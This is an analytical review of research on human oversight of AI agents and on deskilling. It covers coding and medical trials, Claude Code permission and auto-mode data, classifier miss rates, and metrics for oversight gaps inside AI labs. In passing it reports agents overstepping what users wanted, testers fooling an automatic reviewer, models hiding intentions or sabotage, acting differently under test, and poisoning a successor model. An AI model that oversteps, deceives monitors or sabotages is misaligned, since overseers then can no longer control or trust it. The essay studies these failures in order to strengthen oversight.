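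The people who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer needs most. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people working alone learned this skill by making mistakes and fixing them. The AI users were not significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. However, all of them finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people working alone ran out of time.

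They also watched screen recordings to see how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
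| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |

People chose their own approach and the groups are very small, so more capable or curious programmers may simply have asked better questions. But the table suggests a way of using AI that takes a few extra minutes and preserves most of the learning.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports the fraction trials that Chin and colleagues cite. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of problems, against 74% for people who had not. This gap may be too large, because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and people with AI could pass that test without knowing fractions. A larger replication avoided this problem by testing everyone before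 the AI became available, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. People who had used AI also skipped more problems in the first experiment (20% against 11%), but the difference in the replication (10% against 7%) was not significant.

The smaller effect is more trustworthy and still notable after about 15 minutes. It was concentrated among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the test problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about as many as the control group.

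*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial, in which 124 people solved logic puzzles. Some had no AI, and the others paid a small part of their bonus for each request for help, at either a high or a low price. From the test before the AI phase to the test after it, people without AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects a minute, people with expensive help by 1.66, and people with cheap help by 1.32. The evidence for a difference between the no-AI and cheap-help groups is weak (one-sided p < 0.10). The number of requests did not predict how much people learned once the researchers controlled for ability and effort, but the share of time they spent thinking before asking did.

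Wu and colleagues also tried to predict people's later solo performance from how well they did while AI was available. The predictions were too high for people who had used AI. A manager who judges an engineer's skill by work done with AI could overestimate it in the same way.

### A judgement before the AI's answer

If people defer to an AI's answer because they see it too early, it may help to make them commit to their own answer first. *Trusting the Tool* summarises older research in which this reduced over-reliance, but recent trials with doctors suggest the effect is less straightforward.

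Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which nearly 800 people judged skin conditions. Experienced physicians generally kept their accuracy when the AI was wrong, but they deferred to it noticeably more if they saw its suggestion before forming their own view.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 clinicians. Those who saw the AI's analysis before answering scored 85%, and those who answered first and then saw it scored 82%. The difference was not significant, though the trial was too small to detect a difference much below ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, the clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first did 8.9% better.

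These results are compatible because the AI in Everett and colleagues' trial was very good. Clinicians scored 75% without it, and the AI alone did at least as well as either group that used it. Deferring to such a system usually raises the score. In Gaube and colleagues' levels of oversight, the trial measured how well people and AI performed together, not how often people caught the AI's errors. A company that wants the best average result may prefer the AI to go first, but a company that relies on people to catch the AI's rare mistakes should not let it go first.

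The trial also revealed an unexpected problem with having the person answer first. The AI was supposed to analyse each case independently, but it could see the clinician's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, and 3% of the time when the AI did. The AI had apparently anchored on the clinician's answer, so its agreement was weak evidence that the answer was right. Hiding the person's answer from the AI until it has finished its analysis should avoid this.

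### Explanations and warning signals

Explanations can help people check an answer or just make it more convincing. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found that the format of an explanation also matters. They gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each, with either no AI advice or one of three kinds of advice.

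| Advice | Accuracy compared with no AI | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

Radiologists who received a list of alternative diagnoses were the most likely to accept the AI's first choice when it was wrong, although such a list might be expected to encourage doubt. Step-by-step reasoning produced the best results, but radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often as with no explanation, so it did not clearly help them spot errors. The AI's diagnoses were also slightly more accurate in that format. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which the AI was equally accurate in every format, the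 advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians the model's reasoning did not reduce the harm done by biased answers, but the estimates were extremely imprecise.

Laypeople in the skin study benefited most from explanations when the AI was right, gaining about 13% in accuracy, and suffered most when it was wrong, losing about 21%. If both figures are percentage points, explained advice helps on average if the AI is right more than 62% of the time (21/34). With an AI that is right 95% of the time, average accuracy would rise by about 11 points even though people would be much worse at resisting its mistakes. Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether an explanation supports oversight.

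A warning signal seems more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial with 72 physicians, again with errors planted in three of six recommendations. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's overall accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light whose colour came from the average rating of three AI models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

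The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one worked. The traffic light helps only when the other models detect the error. If they make the same error as the first model, a green light could make the physician even less likely to question the wrong answer. The physicians may have relied on AI as much as before, but the AI they relied on was better.

### Planted errors, breaks and rotation

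The dangerous command in Anthropic's test was a planted error, like the fictitious weapons that airport screeners see. The test shows that planted errors can measure how well people supervise agents, but not whether planting them regularly improves supervision, because each tester saw only one. The detection model suggests it might. If planting raises the share of dangerous commands from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, the best cutoff falls, and the reviewer catches 46% of them instead of 10%. The benefit would carry over to real dangers only if reviewers couldn't tell them from the planted ones.

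*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests that when a reviewer misses a planted error, the company could give them a break, move them to another task or retrain them. The studies it cites for breaks and rotation, published from 1996 to 2015, concern vigilance and the monitoring of older kinds of automation, so they can't show how much a break would help someone approving an AI agent's commands.

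Even if fatigue caused the entire fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's figures, and a break completely reversed it, rested testers would still have approved about five dangerous commands out of six. Breaks may be worth having, but they can't make up for people doing the task badly from the start.

### Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi on the design of agents

Mitchell and colleagues conclude more broadly from the research on automation that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that current AI agents support human oversight poorly and also actively wear it down.

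Their argument starts with the user, who has a job to get done and is also supposed to supervise the agent doing it. People cope with the volume of output and approval requests by taking shortcuts. For example, experienced developers may assume that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it passes its tests. As users do less of the work themselves, they lose the skill and situational awareness they would need to take over. Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, observing that the better an automated system is, the less prepared its operator is when it fails.

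Mitchell and colleagues add a possible feedback loop, though they offer no measurements of it in a real agent. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's approval. If tired overseers approve confident plans that are easy to skim, training can reward such plans, making the next agent even harder to supervise properly. Oberman's model of an adviser that builds dependence works similarly.

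They propose a long list of supports, some for the developers of agents and some for the organisations that use them. The experimental evidence for the main ones is uneven:

| Proposed support | Experimental evidence |
|---|---|
| People record their own judgement before seeing the AI's | Tested: reduces deference, but with no significant gain in overall score in Everett and colleagues' trial |
| Automated checks before human review | Partly tested: Anthropic's check caught most dangerous commands, but the test did not show whether such checks make people more attentive |
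| Planted errors | Tested as a measure of performance, not as a way to improve it |
| Breaks and rotation | Tested in older research on vigilance and automation, not with AI agents |
| Regular practice without AI | Not tested as a remedy, though the trials on learning suggest that it could help |
| Tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise | New proposal, not yet tested |
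| Tracking whether an agent's style changes as its overseer tires | New proposal, not yet tested |
| Separating overseers from people who benefit from approval | Not tested in any of these trials |

Planted errors, breaks, rotation and the separation of roles have the practical advantage of not depending on overseers to notice that their own judgement is slipping. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge drawbacks. Monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could use the data to judge the reviewers' performance. Reviewers who know someone is timing them can wait before clicking "approve". Users may also dislike systems that make them think harder.

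Critics could reply that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned when to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, whereas people are expected to authorise an agent's actions while it works. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. The tools do differ in this way, but that doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

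Another reply is that companies should stop asking people to approve routine actions and leave these to automated checks, as Anthropic has done. Mitchell and colleagues also want to reserve human attention for the decisions that need it, but they disagree about the effect on reviewers. Removing the prompts spares reviewers a task they do badly, but it also takes away some of their remaining contact with the agent's work, so they would need another way to practise.

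The experiments support parts of this position better than the whole. The trials on learning show people can learn less when AI does the work for them, and Anthropic's test suggests they become less careful over a long session. No trial has yet shown that supervising an agent, rather than using AI for help, makes people worse supervisors in the long run.

### From one session to several years

The longest of these trials lasted little more than an hour. Liu, Shen, Wu and their colleagues tested participants immediately after taking the AI away, so they can't show whether the effect would have disappeared by the next morning or grown with daily use. It would be unreasonable to assume either that people would lose another six points every working day or that the loss would stay at six points.

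The participants had also learned their skills before the trial. Shen and Tamkin accepted only people with at least a year's experience with Python, and the doctors were all already qualified. A programmer who has worked with agents since the first day of training may have much less skill to lose or fall back on.

The AI changes over the years too. Several of these trials used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which newer models have overtaken. Better models make fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot. Companies also respond to problems by retraining people, changing the interface or hiring someone new, none of which happens during a one-hour trial.

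Researchers could measure the long-term effect by introducing agents to some randomly chosen teams a year or two before others, and repeatedly testing everyone with planted errors and unaided work. Staff turnover would complicate the comparison, and few companies would agree to keep some teams waiting. People on the waiting teams might also use AI anyway. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it, and about a quarter still did so after a stricter warning.

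## How users of deployed AI hand over decisions

AI companies' usage records cover the months of ordinary work that short trials leave out. They show how often people approve an agent's actions, interrupt it or turn off its safeguards while working on their own projects. But the records have no control group, and the company that publishes them usually sells the product.

### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

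Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with the company's agents. To see how habits change with experience, it looks at people who started using Claude Code after 19 September 2025. A "turn" runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
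| Sessions in which the agent never has to ask for approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Experienced users therefore checked fewer actions in advance but stepped in more often. The longest unattended runs also grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across model releases, and Anthropic infers that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to it. The 99.9th percentile fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

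### Declining oversight or supervision by exception

These figures could show oversight declining. People who have seen hundreds of harmless actions may stop looking at new ones, as Anthropic's paid testers seemed to do within a single session.

Anthropic prefers another explanation, that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. An engineer named Kai describes working this way in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. He runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to, but goes back to reviewing by hand when the work affects other teams.

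The rise in interruptions is the main evidence for this explanation, but it is weaker than it looks because Anthropic counted interruptions per turn, and experienced users' turns may contain more actions. Experienced users interrupted 9% of turns and new users 5%, so if experienced users' turns contain twice as many actions, they interrupted slightly less often per action. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) makes this plausible. Each prompt from people who showed expert knowledge of their task led to about 12 actions, compared with about five for novices, although knowing a task is different from having long experience with the tool. Many interruptions also had little to do with catching errors. About 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

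The evidence for a decline also has problems. Claude Code asked before each action by default at the time, so some users may have wanted it to act without asking from the start and taken a while to find the setting. Someone who completed 750 sessions in the roughly five months the study covered must also have averaged about five a day. People who are uneasy about letting an agent run freely may never use one that much, so the comparison may be partly between different kinds of people.

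The study did not measure what share of serious errors each group catches, which researchers would need to know to choose between the two explanations.

Users may also keep the larger decisions for themselves. Anthropic estimates that in about 400,000 interactive sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. This division can work well if users can tell good work from bad. Among sessions that ran into trouble, experts reached a verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%, even after adjustment for the type and value of the work. People who lose their knowledge of a subject would probably get worse at correcting an agent that has gone wrong.

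On Anthropic's platform for software developers, people appeared to be involved in 87% of AI agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step is less practical in a long task. Complex work isn't necessarily dangerous, and only 0.8% of all actions appeared irreversible, but complex work is harder to check afterwards.

### Permission prompts in practice

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. If the two figures are comparable, refusals fell by more than half, from 7% to 3%, but the agent may also have been proposing fewer bad commands.

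A perfect reviewer would approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The 39% rejection rate for plans is more informative because it suggests that users do consider some decisions. But people can reject a plan just because it isn't what they wanted, so this rate doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous one.

Many users have set up the agent to ask them less often. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking for approval. That share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks, which is one of the few measured rates for this kind of change. Many of these rules allowed any command that starts with "python". A Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere, so one such rule removes most of the protection. A quarter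 of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether.

The invented payment team was more careful when it decided to approve by category, because it kept the prompts for payments and the database.

### Automatic checks as the default

Anthropic's answer was auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, decides whether an action may go ahead. According to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic previewed it in March and made it available to all users in July. On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless users had already chosen a different setting. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on the same plans the following week. It promised to email the administrators of Enterprise customers before changing their default. The current documentation,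 *Choose a permission mode*, states that the classifier "reviews actions instead of you".

Some actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project, skip the classifier. For the rest, a fast filter flags anything suspicious, and a slower step reasons about the flagged actions. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

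To compare manual approval with auto mode in real use, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such analysis. An AI model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, with 7 for harm such as deleting rows from a live database. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm (7 or above) that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

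This agrees with the test on paid testers, but it doesn't establish that auto mode made people safer. Users chose their own mode, perhaps for different kinds of work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the share of sessions flagged in each mode. For example, if the company flagged 1 in 1,000 manual sessions and 3 in 1,000 auto-mode sessions, and all the others were harmless, auto mode would have a slightly higher rate of serious harm, at 7.2 per 100,000 sessions compared with 6.3 in manual mode.

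### Whether a better check is a loss of oversight

Auto mode adds a safeguard for people who used to bypass permission checks. It also ignores rules broad enough to let the agent run any code. For people who approved everything by habit, it replaces a check that rarely worked with one that works most of the time.

The trade is less attractive for people who used to review carefully, and Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for them. In its early tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly have been from 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

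The software developer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. He wants more independent confirmation of the company's security claims, and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. Such limits work even when nobody notices the dangerous action.

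A prompt that nobody reads adds almost nothing to people's ability to understand or stop an agent, so little is lost by removing it. The case for automatic checks is strong for single actions, but replacing prompts with these checks may weaken oversight in less direct ways.

Anthropic suggests that experienced users may interrupt more because they have developed better instincts for when to step in. If those instincts come from weeks of approving individual actions, new users who started after 14 August may never develop them. Anthropic could investigate this by comparing people who joined shortly before and shortly after that date.

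Auto mode may also give human reviewers more to do later. Among Team and Enterprise customers, its users submit about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program. More productive teams may have adopted it first, so the mode may not have caused the whole difference. But if it did, and colleagues spend the same total time on reviews, each change gets about 20% less review time on average.

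### Noticing that the check has gone wrong

An automatic check can make each action safer but also make its own failures harder for people to notice. Suppose an update causes the classifier to overlook one type of deletion. Users hear about the actions it blocks but don't have to approve the ones it allows, so nothing on their screens would change. The same mistake would also affect every customer, whereas human reviewers differ in what they miss.

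The old prompts did not provide a good alarm. In the test with paid testers, people refused only about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed. Those refusals would have been hard to find among the many ordinary ones.

Random spot checks by experts wouldn't help much. If one in every 10,000 allowed actions is dangerous, a sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. Planting dangerous actions is more efficient. In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, and Apollo then retested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Because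 an update can improve a check overall and still open new gaps, companies need to repeat such tests after each update.

Someone also has to decide what the classifier should have blocked. Anthropic took its 52 real cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later review had flagged it, so the test relied partly on human judgement. As people review fewer actions, the company will have to collect such cases deliberately, or it may end up using one AI model to confirm another's decisions. The comparison of real sessions already depended on an AI model's grades.

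Replacing a weak human check with a stronger automated one does not reduce human oversight if people who aren't involved in the routine work keep testing it and can still recognise its mistakes. Otherwise, users are safer only as long as the automated check happens to work.

### Comparable figures from OpenAI

OpenAI introduced a similar option for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of 10,000 actions, based on the company's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a restricted area where the agent needs no approval. With manual approval, a person would have had to review the other 720. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four of the seven cases, which left three interruptions for the user.

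Trębacz and colleagues also saw habits like those of Claude Code users, so the problem is evidently not limited to one product. Some people switched to full access to avoid approval prompts, and a sizeable minority inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python".

They tested the reviewer on actions that users had already approved, to check that it wouldn't get in people's way, and it accepted 99.1% of them. This shows that the reviewer is convenient, but users may approve by habit, so agreeing with them is poor evidence of safety. In a separate test on artificial cases where an agent overstepped its instructions, the reviewer refused 90.3%. They warn that testers managed to mislead the reviewer and that it can't protect against a model that hides its intentions. It also never sees what the agent does inside the restricted area.

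According to OpenAI, automatic review accounted for most of its own staff's use of the Codex desktop app by April 2026, and its share was growing. Two studies that Anthropic cites are broader, but their findings are mixed. Sarkar (2025) found that experienced developers are more likely to accept code written by agents, while a survey by Pan and colleagues (2025) found that agents in working products tend to be simple and supervised by people.

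### Advice in Claude.ai conversations

People can also hand over decisions to a chatbot that takes no actions of its own. For *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), Sharma and colleagues classified 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could disempower someone:

- Reality distortion: the AI could lead the person to false beliefs, for example by confirming that the government is following them.
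- Value judgement distortion: the person lets the AI decide what is right or wrong.
- Action distortion: the person lets the AI make personal decisions or write messages that they send unchanged.

A small AI model first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest for each type as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe". The ratings mostly concern potential, because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or does next.

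Severe cases were rare, and the most common type, reality distortion, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. Signs that a person had actually adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of all conversations, and signs that they had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. Some had sent a message the AI had drafted and immediately regretted it.

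Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, especially from about June 2025. It rose even within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the increase. But the people who leave ratings may have changed. For instance, if models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer users may complain about them, and personal conversations would then make up more of the rated sample.

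Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favourably than average. Ratings were also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but not when they had acted on the AI's advice against their own values. This partly supports the worry behind Oberman's model, that a system trained on approval will learn to encourage dependence. However, when the researchers used one of Anthropic's standard training models to choose the best of up to 32 answers, disempowering answers became neither much more nor much less common.

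The main weakness is the automated labelling. Over 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Small errors can also distort the rates of rare outcomes. If the AI wrongly rated one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe reality distortion, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the reported cases. The study probably missed some real cases too, since its first filter discarded roughly a tenth of the relevant conversations. The percentages are best read as rough orders of magnitude, and the differences between topics are more reliable than any single rate.

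### What usage logs cannot reveal

Logs record what people click but not how carefully they think, so someone who understands a command at a glance can leave the same record as someone who never reads it.

The logs are also incomplete. Anthropic can't reliably link requests on its developer platform into whole sessions, or see whether a customer's staff review the results later. Its study of 400,000 sessions left out agents that run without a user present, which account for a substantial share of activity. The study also couldn't determine whether people kept the code. The Claude.ai study analysed each conversation separately, so it couldn't show whether individual users became more dependent from month to month.

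The main limitation of usage data is that it can't show how well people would do without the AI. To learn that, researchers have to measure people's unaided work before and after they start using it.

### Colonoscopies without AI

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious growths on the screen. They then switched it on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

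The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before and the three months after the tool arrived. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjustment for age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors used to the tool became less motivated and less focused without it.

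But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that this heavier workload could have caused the decline. The clinics with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

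In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the earlier 28.4%, though the difference was not statistically significant. Across 20 randomised trials, AI raised detection by about eight percentage points. If it helped here too, something other than lost skill, such as a different mix of patients, may have lowered detection in both groups. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that AI looked better in earlier trials partly because doctors in the comparison groups had become worse without it.

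A later Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI, and counted patients with at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
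|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse once the AI was removed. The study was prospective and lasted much longer than the Polish one, but it also lacked a control group that never used AI. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of more than two. This makes a large loss of skill less likely but does not rule out one almost as big as the Polish estimate. The Norwegian doctors also stopped using AI entirely in the last phase, whereas the Polish doctors kept switching between days with and without it. Relying on the tool could make doctors less attentive on days without it, even if their skill is intact.

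## Measuring and checking automation inside AI companies

The colonoscopy studies were possible because doctors still did some examinations without AI. Researchers who study programmers are losing that comparison. METR (2026) reported in February that its trial, which asks developers to do about half their tasks without AI, was getting harder to run. More developers were unwilling to take part, even for $50 an hour on tasks of their own choosing. Between 30% and 50% said they were keeping some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. The trial was therefore missing the developers who expect most from AI and the tasks where it might help them most.

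AI companies face the same difficulty. They also face some of their own, because the systems they oversee help build the next systems and the tools for overseeing them.

### AI that helps to build and check AI

*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that AI monitors are now the main oversight of AI agents inside AI companies, and that developers often build these monitors from their own models. An agent and its monitor may then miss the same mistakes, which is a correlated failure. If the agent is preparing training data for the next model, a mistake that both miss can end up in a system that will later check other agents. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes a deliberate version, in which a misaligned model tries to poison its successor. A search for deliberate sabotage could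 miss the accidental version.

Human review also takes up a larger share of the total time as AI speeds up other work. The Decoder reports that reviewing code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Suppose a change to a company's software takes ten hours, eight to write and test and two to review. If AI makes the writing and testing ten times faster, the total falls to 2.8 hours, and review takes up 71% of it. Halving the review time would then save more than a third of the total, up from a tenth before.

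*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves. AI could narrow this gap because agents leave detailed logs, companies can monitor them constantly, which few human employees would accept, and researchers who no longer write code have more time to check it. It could also widen the gap, because agents produce more work to check and researchers who stop handling the code themselves may lose the knowledge they need to find errors.

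A company can therefore do more oversight than before and still fall further short of what it needs. For example, a company might need 1,000 hours of careful review a week and do 900. After automating its research, it might need 3,000 hours and do 1,800. Review would have doubled, but the shortfall would have grown from 100 hours to 1,200.

### Fourteen ways to measure automated research

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research, how fast AI is improving and whether oversight is keeping up. Each metric has weaknesses, so they recommend using several together.

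| What the metric tracks | Who could collect it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI's scores on research tasks | Companies, outside evaluators | Test tasks are tidier than real research, and models soon reach the top score |
| 2. People, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | Companies, outside researchers | Results depend on who takes part and which tasks they get |
| 3. Share of staged sabotage that oversight catches | Companies | A test environment may differ from real work |
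| 4. Misaligned behaviour in tests | Companies, outside evaluators | Models may recognise the test and behave better |
| 5. Fall in the computing power needed for a given score | Companies, outside researchers | Better data or larger training runs may explain the gain |
| 6. Staff estimates of how much AI helps them | Companies, with surveys that outsiders could design | People misjudge their own productivity |
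| 7. AI's part in high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run | Companies | Staff may play down AI's part to protect their reputations |
| 8. How researchers divide their time | Companies, with tracking software | Time on screen differs from attention |
| 9. Defects in AI-made work, by level of review | Companies | Nobody can count defects that nobody finds |
| 10. AI's attempts to subvert real research | Companies | AI may hide an attempt, and an innocent mistake may look like one |
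| 11. Number of researchers and the spread of their performance | Companies; outsiders can estimate numbers | Companies may hire more people until automation is nearly complete |
| 12. Uses of computing power | Companies; outsiders can make estimates | Valuable safety work may need little computing power |
| 13. Computing costs as a share of research spending | Companies | The share also rises when chips become dearer |
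| 14. Actions AI may take without human approval | Companies | Practice may differ from the written permissions |

Metric 9 comes closest to measuring the oversight gap itself. A company would take random samples of code changes, data analyses and training logs, and record who reviewed each one, what defects turned up and when. But weaker checking can make this record look better, as in Anthropic's experience with its earlier models. Suppose 100 serious defects enter the code each month. At first, reviewers find 60 and tests after review find another 30, so 10 go unnoticed. If reviewers then find only 40 and tests only 20, recorded defects fall from 90 to 60 and the software appears to be improving, even though unnoticed defects have risen from 10 to 40.

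Metric 3 avoids this problem because the company knows how many acts of sabotage it staged. It shows what the oversight system can catch, which may be more than the system catches day to day. As Chan and colleagues describe it, the metric scores the system as a whole, so a better monitor could hide a decline in human performance unless the company scored the two separately.

Surveys are the easiest of these measurements to run but among the hardest to interpret. In a METR (2026) survey published in May, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Anthropic's February risk report used a staff survey, but METR (2026) concluded that the results provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the framing of the questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees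 4x more productive* similarly criticises a later Anthropic figure for coming from a survey that was "mostly capturing vibes". If people can't estimate how much AI helps them, they probably can't estimate how much of their own understanding they have lost either.

### Anthropic's September figures

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a first set of measurements from inside the company. They cover how much of Anthropic's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates computing power.

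For the first measurement, Anthropic used a scale from the research group Epoch AI. It runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, through assistance, collaboration and AI-led work to AL5, where AI works alone. At AL4, AI does most of a task from high-level instructions and people only supervise. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news account of the method, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

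To get these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. It arranged them in a hierarchy of 542 entries, 378 of which were the most specific kinds of task. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

### Claude as the judge of its own role

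Using Claude made it practical to examine thousands of tasks, and the second model provided some check on the first. But the two models may make the same mistakes, and both depended on the company's written records. Those records include a complete log of an agent's work but may omit a problem that a researcher solved on the walk home. The ratings could therefore overstate AI's role even if neither model deliberately skewed them.

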